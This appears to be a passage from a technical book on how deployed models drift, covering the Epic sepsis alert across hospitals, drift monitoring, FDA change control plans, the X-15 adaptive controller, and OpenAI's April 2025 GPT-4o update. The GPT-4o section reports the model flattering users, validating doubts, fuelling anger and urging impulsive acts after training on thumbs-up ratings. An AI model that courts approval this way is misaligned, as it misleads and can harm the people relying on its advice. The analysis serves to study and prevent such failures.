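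The share of correct alerts also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), evaluates version 2 without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, 4% were correct, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

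The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences when receiving alerts throughout a shift. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour silence reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model.

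### Differences between hospitals

At each of the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for the score that would find 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that finds 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis who trigger no alert | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
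| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Such differences belong mainly to the runtime data path and the operational design domain, because patients and records differ between hospitals. In this study they also involve the trained model, because each system had adjusted the parameters. The table therefore compares four related models, and a score of 25 may not mean the same thing in all of them.

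The evidence that performance varies is strong, but the reasons are less clear. Version 2 did worse at the two specialist centres, which treat more complex patients and see more sepsis that begins during the stay. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports a similar pattern among nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. These factors tend to occur together, so comparing a few hospitals can hardly separate their effects.

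Version 2 also depends on hospital routine, because its scores in the first hour are reliable only if a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The study excluded these patients, so its results do not count them as missed.

Even within one hospital, the same measurement can be informative on one ward and not on another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Part of this gap may come from differences in patient numbers, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results.

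### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for a patient's recorded inputs and y for the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis. The probability of a particular combination can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and p(x | y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. Specialists distinguish kinds of shift by which part changes:

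- In an input shift, or covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A hospital might open a cancer ward, so that unusual blood counts become more common, while the risk for a patient with a given record is the same as before. The model can still do worse if it learned from few such patients.
- In a shift of outcome frequency, or prior shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes rarer or more common, but patients who have it look the same in the records.
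- In a shift of the relation between inputs and outcome, the concept drift of the first chapter, p(y | x) changes. If surgeons start giving antibiotics to everyone before an operation, an antibiotic in the record no longer suggests an infection.

Real changes often combine these shifts. A change in how often the outcome occurs also changes p(y | x), because the same symptoms are less likely to indicate the disease when it is rare.

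Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning 90% of patients without sepsis trigger no alert. The table shows 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have sepsis.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |
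| Overall error rate | 11.0% | 10.2% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. A patient with sepsis is eight times as likely to trigger an alert as one without (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. At 2%, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%.

The overall error rate falls slightly in the second column, so the distribution-shift bracket in the identity from the first chapter would be negative. This would suggest that the model had improved, even though nurses found that six in seven alerts were false. The safety case for an alert therefore needs limits on missed cases and on false alerts per correct alert, as well as an overall error rate.

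The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but they often differ between hospitals. Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts are correct, because a far smaller share of its patients without sepsis trigger one. If MetroHealth had Michigan's specificity of 83%, about 6% of its alerts would be correct instead of 20%.

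### April 2020 at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital was using version 1 of the sepsis model, whose weights are fixed, so the model's behaviour on the wards could change without anyone modifying it.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

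Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whose records differed in ways that affected the model's output.

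Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures how many of the extra alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure, and whether a patient with COVID-19 organ failure has sepsis depends partly on the definition of sepsis. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections. The pause was a reasonable decision about the whole system, but it is not evidence that the model's predictions had become worse.

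Shifts can also build up slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model for intensive care trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Of 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, about 11 would have sepsis, and the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

### What monitoring can detect before the outcomes are known

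Drift monitoring means checking regularly whether a deployed model's inputs, outputs or results have changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on the subject. True outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch the inputs and predictions instead. In a hospital, they could track the share of missing blood counts, the distribution of scores and the number of alerts.

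Monitoring the share of patients with alerts would have worked well in 2020. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, that share stayed between 9% and 10%. It rose to 11% one week after the first case and to 15% a week later. On these pooled figures, an alarm set at 13% would have gone off about a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the predictions are worse. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, thousands of healthy young patients will change the distribution of scores, though the model may work as well as before for everyone else. It is more dangerous when the predictions get worse and no alarm goes off. Suppose 5% of patients with scores between 20 and 30 used to develop sepsis, and a more aggressive strain of bacteria raises this to 10% without affecting the early symptoms. The inputs and scores look the same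 as before, so a monitor that uses only them can't detect the change.

The term "label drift" can hide this gap. Naveed and colleagues use it for a shift in the model's predictions, which engineers can see immediately, but a shift in the true frequency of sepsis becomes visible only once someone has established which patients had it.

When outcomes are available, the number of cases limits what monitoring can find. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and detected no drift over 24 weeks, which is too short to rule out a slow decline. They had about 243 sepsis cases a week, enough to measure a sensitivity of 82% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The group's two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, together had about four cases a week. A weekly sensitivity estimate for these two hospitals would have a standard error of 19 points, so a serious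 decline could go unnoticed for months.

Naveed and colleagues cite a review of monitoring for medical AI that found little evidence and little practical guidance. Outcomes are harder to interpret once clinicians act on the alerts, because treatment can change the outcome (see the next chapter).

### Local validation or a fixed threshold

Setting a single threshold for all hospitals would take the developer little work, make results comparable, and prevent a hospital from raising the threshold simply because staff complain about alerts, but with version 2 the effects would differ greatly between hospitals. At a threshold of 25, version 2 would find fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, where it finds only 60% even at 14. At Emory it would find more than 60%, but with more false alerts than the table shows.

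The alternative is local validation, in which each hospital runs the model silently on its own patients, compares the scores with outcomes and chooses a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and their results support it, but it takes time and skilled staff. A hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Mass General Brigham as a whole sees that many in less than two weeks, but its two critical access hospitals would need about 90 weeks. By then their patients or routines might have changed. For such hospitals, a threshold chosen from the pooled results of similar hospitals is probably safer than one based on a few dozen local cases.

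The result of local validation also depends on the label. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that tested version 1 against diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 at Michigan. The hospitals differed too, so the label may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that tests the model against the kind of codes Epic used in training could approve it without learning whether it gives clinicians any early warning.

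Where there are enough cases, local validation is the better remedy, provided that the hospital uses a clinical definition of sepsis and counts only predictions made before anyone suspected it. The chosen threshold should then stay fixed until the next validation. If software had raised the threshold whenever alerts became too frequent in April 2020, it could have kept the share of patients with alerts near 9%. But if the additional alerts were correct, it would also have suppressed alerts for hundreds of seriously ill patients a day.

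## Retraining on data from use: a ChatGPT update and the FDA's change plans

When a hospital's patients change, the developer of a model used there can retrain it on newer records. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining a model twice a year raised its average AUROC over six simulated years from 0.875 to 0.893. But data from use may also include people's reactions to the model's output, and training on those reactions can make the next version worse. OpenAI believes this contributed to the problems with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

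### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed too much at pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that they flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem from early use, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick, partial remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

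To make such an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect which answers the model learns to give.

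The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and better use of user feedback. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- offline evaluations, which score the model on prepared data sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality
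- hands-on testing by experienced staff
- safety evaluations, mostly about direct harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to go with the good scores over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

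### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The two accounts establish that the new version was sycophantic, that its training included an additional feedback signal and that the release tests missed the problem, but not which change caused it. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

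The first account more definitely attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so it is unclear how new the additional signal was. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by repeating the training with a different change left out each time and measuring sycophancy in each resulting model. Neither account reports such an experiment, so user feedback remains a plausible explanation from the people best placed to know.

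### How approval becomes a training signal

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a secure job tomorrow and live off an untested business idea. The model can warn of the risks or praise the plan. Suppose also that the primary signal is higher for the warning, but users prefer the praise.

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 50% weight on feedback |
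|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The preferred answer changes when the weight on feedback passes 37.5%, which could explain how changes that are harmless separately become harmful together. Suppose the weight starts at 20% and each of three changes effectively raises it by 10 percentage points. Any one of them brings it to 30%, and the model still points out the risks, so developers who test each change separately would approve all three. But two together bring it to 40%, and training then favours praise.

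A feedback loop forms when users rate the new version's answers and the developers train on those ratings. If the model now mostly praises users, the new data contain few ratings of careful answers. Users who dislike flattery may also rate less often or leave, so more of the ratings would come from people who enjoy it. OpenAI's accounts describe only one round of this process, so we don't know whether further rounds would have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The model's parameters stayed fixed between updates, so this was retraining rather than online learning.

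The loop also weakens the A/B test. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, just as the emergency brake did well when developers scored it with its own faulty reward function. More participants would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed the fault.

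### An alert that prevents its own confirmation

When clinicians act on a medical model's correct warning, they can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of an alert for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. The record then shows a high predicted risk followed by no event, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

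*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect with a published model and real patient records. When the model predicted a bad outcome for an untreated patient, the simulation added a treatment with some probability. If the patient had the bad outcome in the original data, the treatment removed it with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model and its true predictive ability had not changed.

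The alert from the previous chapter, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, can illustrate the size of the effect. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would develop the condition without the alert. The model flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900.

| Share of the 80 whom extra treatment protects | Recorded cases | Flagged cases | Measured sensitivity | Alerts that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
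| None | 100 | 80 | 80% | 47% |
| Half | 60 | 40 | 67% | 31% |
| Three quarters | 40 | 20 | 50% | 18% |
| All | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column leaves out the protected patients, who look like false alarms in the record. Counting them as false alarms lowers the share of correct alerts to 24% if treatment protects half of the 80, and to 12% if it protects three quarters. If treatment protected all 80, the share would fall to zero and the alert would appear useless.

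Retraining on these records can remove the protection. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain combination of symptoms would go into shock without treatment, and the hospital sets the alert threshold at 20%. Because of the alerts, only 10% go into shock. The retrained model estimates their risk at 10%, which is below the threshold, and stops raising alerts. Clinicians then treat fewer of these patients early, and the rate of shock rises back towards 40%.

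Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects for models that predict death and acute kidney injury in intensive care. The simulations used 130,000 admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They covered three situations: retraining a model after a period of use, building a new model after another was already in use, and running two models at the same time. Use of the models changed the data in ways that made models perform worse. The second situation matters even to a developer who never retrains, because a new mortality model can learn from patients whom another model's alerts have protected from kidney injury.

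The results of such a simulation depend on assumptions about how often clinicians follow an alert and how well the treatment works. The effect can also reverse. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death confirms the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that cause harm while staying accurate after deployment. It also finds that a drop in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is benefiting patients. A hospital therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model needs retraining.

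In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected. These records are necessary but don't solve the problem, because developers who exclude treated patients from the training data lose many of the sickest. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give cleaner data, but those patients could miss the benefit of a possibly useful warning. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls for new methods that can distinguish a real shift from the effects of successful treatment.

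### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

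The FDA explained what a plan for an AI device should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition is the FDA's August 2025 guidance of the same title, which keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.
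- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and install the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another and the cumulative effect of them all.

The guidance is not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, but an authorised plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not allow unrestricted replacement of the model. The next chapter covers systems that learn while they operate.

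### A feeding-tube detector and its planned update

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images forward in the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to support more types of X-ray machine. The FDA does not specify the numbers, so those below are invented.

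In the description of modifications, the manufacturer states that sensitivity will rise from 85% to more than 90% and that specificity will stay above 90%. The impact assessment lists two risks: extra false alarms could delay other urgent images, and retraining on images from new machines could make the model worse on images from old ones.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer collects new images, and radiologists label them. A separate team holds a fixed test set of 400 images with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The update passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 90% for both sensitivity and specificity.

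The retrained model finds 372 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 93%, with an interval from 90.5% to 95.5%. It correctly leaves 1,840 of the other 2,000 images unflagged, or 92%, with an interval from 90.8% to 93.2%. With these results, it passes. The old model found 340 of the same 400 tubes. The new one finds 45 that the old one missed but misses 13 that the old one found. The team should look at those 13 images before the release. If they all show small children, the new model poses a new danger that can't be seen from its higher average.

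The model does less well on images from the new X-ray machine. It finds 44 of 50 misplaced tubes, or 88%, with a confidence interval from about 79% to 97%. This interval is too wide to show that the software works as well as it does on existing machines. Under the FDA's recommendations, the manufacturer records the failure and does not extend the software to the new machine. It can still release the retrained model for the old machines, because that change has its own criteria.

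After the release, the manufacturer compares the software's flags with the radiologists' findings. The FDA asks whether there will be criteria for returning to a previous version. Here the manufacturer restores the old model if the new one flags fewer than 85% of misplaced tubes in any month. With 60 cases a month and a true sensitivity of 93%, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so a result below 85% would rarely occur by chance. The manufacturer also has to keep the old version's complete configuration, including the software around the model.

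This device has an advantage over a sepsis alert because its flags affect how soon a radiologist looks at an image, but not where the tube is on it. The radiologists' findings therefore remain usable as labels for the next retraining, unless the flags influence their judgement.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a manufacturer compared only with the most recent version and accepted a loss of up to 2 percentage points in sensitivity each time, five updates could reduce sensitivity by 10 points.

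The plan doesn't cover using the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung as well. The manufacturer would need a new application for that, however good the results. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers. That manufacturer must also apply again, which is sensible given how much the definition of sepsis changed the measured performance of Epic's model.

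*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original limits for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set. No patient could appear in more than one data set, and the manufacturer had to show that results for subgroups were no worse than with the previous version.

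### How often manufacturers use these plans

Few AI devices have a plan, though the counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study that found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* finds 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 counts add up to 50, more than the 43 for all three years, so the researchers must have selected or classified devices differently. The radiology review also had to resolve contradictions between the FDA's database and its published summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

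The public summaries of those 34 devices contain no plans for continuous monitoring and don't specify how much drift would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA such details confidentially, but hospitals can't check them. These studies count and describe plans, so they don't show whether updates made under a plan are safer.

### The GPT-4o update under a change plan

The FDA's rules did not govern the GPT-4o update, but the three parts of a change plan can still be applied to it. The description of modifications would have listed the new feedback signal, the memory changes and the fresher data. It would also have needed a measurable goal. OpenAI wanted the model's personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", but no test can confirm that until someone defines those terms.

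The update would probably have passed a modification protocol that contained only the tests OpenAI ran, because the scores were good and no acceptance limit applied to sycophancy. Under a protocol with only numerical limits, the testers' unease might even have had less influence than it did. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when the measurements look good.

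The impact assessment had the best chance of catching the fault, because it requires the developer to consider what could go wrong with each change and with all of them together. Staff already knew about the risk of sycophancy, and would quite likely have included it if asked to list the dangers of rewarding approval. This is a judgement made in hindsight, though, and listing the risk would not have prevented the fault unless it led to a test in the protocol. For example, developers could ask the model factual questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, then count how often the opinion changes the answer. They would have to run this test on the final combined model as well as on each change.

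A plan cannot set a limit for a harm that nobody has thought of, but it can reduce the number of people exposed by requiring that updates be released gradually, that people read complaints and that the old version be kept ready. OpenAI's rollback limited exposure in this way, and the company now plans an early test phase with volunteers. These measures help most with harms that appear quickly. If a chatbot made some users emotionally dependent over several months, two days of monitoring would reveal little, and restoring the old model would not undo the harm. The monitoring of medical devices has a similar gap. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing updates to medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

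### Reusing the test set

A fixed test set lets developers compare versions, but it becomes less useful each time they learn from it. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

Suppose the feeding-tube manufacturer trains 20 candidate models, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 90%. None should pass, but each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Results on the same images are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure but does not remove the risk. The correction used for the landing aid's candidate models would divide the 2.5% by 20 and widen the interval. The lower end for the model that found 93% of the tubes would then be about 89%, so that model would fail. The protocol should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

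That correction no longer works if developers adjust each model in response to the last result. One remedy is for the team holding the test set to reveal only "pass" or "fail". After k tests there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so there is a limit to how many different models the developers could have been led to submit. The Hoeffding bound from the aviation chapter then holds for all of them if δ is divided by 2^k:

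ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 10,000 independent test cases and δ = 0.01, the allowed gap is 1.5 percentage points for a single model, 2.4 points after ten pass-or-fail tests and 3.0 points after twenty. The bound no longer holds if the developers learn anything else, such as which images the model got wrong. They need that information to examine the 13 newly missed tubes, so the manufacturer could release those images for study and replace them with new ones.

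Test sets also become outdated as hospitals buy new machines and treat different patients. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data. If the manufacturer changes the test set and the model at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the score. Running the old and new models on both test sets separates the two effects.

### Which evidence carries over to new parameters

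Test results for a model do not automatically carry over to its retrained version. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* makes the same point about hospitals. However, evidence about other parts of the system can remain valid.

| Evidence for the old version | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of how staff use the device | Still valid if the use is unchanged, but new kinds of error may need analysis |
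| Checks of the labelling procedure | Still valid for the procedure, but the new labels need checking |
| Qualification of the training and conversion software | Still valid for the same versions and settings |
| Comparison of the trained and inference models | Repeat |
| Test results and mathematical proofs about the model | Repeat |
| Record of performance in use | A basis for comparison, not a measurement of the new model |

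For a model that gives one of a few fixed answers, engineers can put a limit on how much the old results contribute. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. On the same distribution of inputs, this gives

R(new) ≤ R(old) + P(the two models disagree)

Measuring how often the old and retrained models disagree requires a representative sample of recent inputs, but no labels. If long use has shown that the old model is wrong on 3% of images, and the two models disagree on 1%, the retrained model's error rate is at most 4%, apart from sampling error. For a minor correction, this limit may be useful evidence before the full tests are complete.

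The inequality is much less useful when the new model is a large improvement. The two feeding-tube models disagree on 58 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 14.5%. The old model missed 15%, so the inequality shows only that the new one misses at most 29.5%. In the test, it missed 7%. The more a retrained model differs from its predecessor, the less evidence the old results provide about its performance, even if every difference is an improvement. The inequality also applies only to averages, so the models could disagree on just 1% of cases while the new one fails on every case in a small group.

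The comparison is harder still for a chatbot, because two versions of GPT-4o would rarely write identical answers and a difference in wording may not matter. Developers would need to define which differences count, such as when only one answer recommends seeing a doctor. If they had used a definition that ignored flattery, they would have found little disagreement between the April update and the previous version.

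## Learning during operation: adaptive aircraft and agents trained on live systems

A developer who retrains a model can compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. EASA's guidance excludes online learning, which leaves no time for this comparison. NASA has nevertheless flown aircraft whose controllers adjust themselves in flight, first the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and later a modified F-15 fighter. Its reports describe the successes and problems in unusual detail.

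### The self-adjusting gain of the X-15

The X-15 reached 354,200 feet (108 km), where there is almost no air. A tail movement that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air has hardly any effect at that height, so the controller needs a different gain in different conditions. The gain is how far the controller moves the tail surfaces for each degree per second of difference between the commanded and actual rotation rates.

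NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how an adaptive system on one of the three X-15s set its own gains. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the gain was close to the highest stable value. It then kept the oscillation below a preset size. When the aircraft descended into denser air, the tail surfaces became more effective, the oscillation grew, and the system lowered the gain.

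The system followed a fixed rule for adjusting one number for each axis (pitch, roll and yaw) and used no training data, so it was not machine learning. But it raises the same problem for a safety case as online learning, because the aircraft's response depended on numbers that nobody had set before take-off.

The system flew 65 times, and pilots found it clearly better than fixed gains during re-entry, when flying conditions change fastest. In a simulator, it made the aircraft handle acceptably even after engineers had altered the aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided. That result assumes the gain is near its highest stable value, but in flight it often was not. Slack in the mechanical linkages masked small oscillations, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the air had become dense. The system also responded to electrical noise as if it were an oscillation and lowered the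 gain.

More dangerously, large commands from the pilot could push the electronic signals to their limits, where a small oscillation no longer showed. The system then raised the gain past the stable range, and an oscillation built up until the tail surfaces were moving at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no movement for roll. On two flights this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

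### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the adaptive X-15 to about 261,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the equipment because it did not count as critical to the flight. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him he was in good shape. The aircraft gradually turned away from its direction of flight and went into a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

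The aircraft came out of the spin after about 30 seconds, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that loads from the oscillation broke up the aircraft. They also conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunctions. Adams was supposed to switch off the adaptive system when he took direct control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. The adaptive system was therefore one of several causes, though it was the one that destroyed the aircraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues,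 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

As a fallback, the system had fixed-gain channels that ran in parallel with the adaptive ones and would keep the aircraft controllable if an adaptive circuit failed. They gave no protection when an adaptive circuit correctly applied its rule to misleading signals. Because they ran all the time, they also set a lower limit on the gain, but the danger in the dive was that the gain was too high.

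### An adaptive controller with a proof

Control engineers later looked for update rules that they could prove stable. The simplest case has one quantity x, such as the rate at which the aircraft pitches. Writing x′ for its rate of change,

x′ = px + bu

where u is the deflection of the control surface. The constants p and b describe the aircraft, and the designer knows only that b is positive. The designer specifies a desired response m to the pilot's command c:

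m′ = −am + ac

The positive number a determines how quickly m approaches c. The controller sets u = kx + lc, with two adjustable gains, k and l. A designer who knew p and b would choose k\* = −(a + p)/b and l\* = a/b, because x would then follow the same equation as m. Without that knowledge, the controller adjusts the gains in response to the tracking error e = x − m:

k′ = −γex
l′ = −γec

Here γ is the learning rate, not the discount factor of the emergency brake. If x is positive and too large, the rule lowers k, which pushes x down.

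Substituting these definitions gives an equation for the error:

e′ = −ae + b[(k − k\*)x + (l − l\*)c]

To show that the error stays under control, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles energy and is zero only when everything is right:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)[(k − k\*)² + (l − l\*)²]

The rate of change of the first term is ee′, which contains the product of be and the square bracket in the error equation. The update rule makes the second term contribute the same product with a minus sign. The two cancel, leaving

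V′ = −ae²

V therefore never increases, and since e²/2 is part of V, the error can never exceed √(2V₀), where V₀ is the starting value of V. The total of e² over time is also finite, so the error tends to zero for any bounded command. The proof does not require knowing the values of p and b, so it still holds after damage that changes them, although the damage itself may raise V.

Suppose p = 1, b = 1 and a = 2. The ideal gains are then −3 and 2. If both gains start at zero and there is no initial error, V₀ is 13/(2γ), so the error stays below √(13/γ). At γ = 10 this is about 1.1 degrees per second. If the pilot commands 1 degree per second, this bound is larger than the command. A safety requirement would probably need a much tighter limit.

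The proof also does not guarantee that the gains become correct. With a steady command, any two gains that add up to −1, such as −1.5 and 0.5, give zero error, and the updates then stop. If the pilot doubles the command with those gains in place, x begins to change only a quarter as fast as m. The controller needs varied commands to find the correct gains, so good performance in steady flight is poor evidence that it will perform well in the next manoeuvre.

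### How actuators and noise break the proof

The derivation assumes that the control surface carries out the command u exactly and at once. If d is the difference between the actual and the commanded deflection, the result becomes

V′ = −ae² + bed

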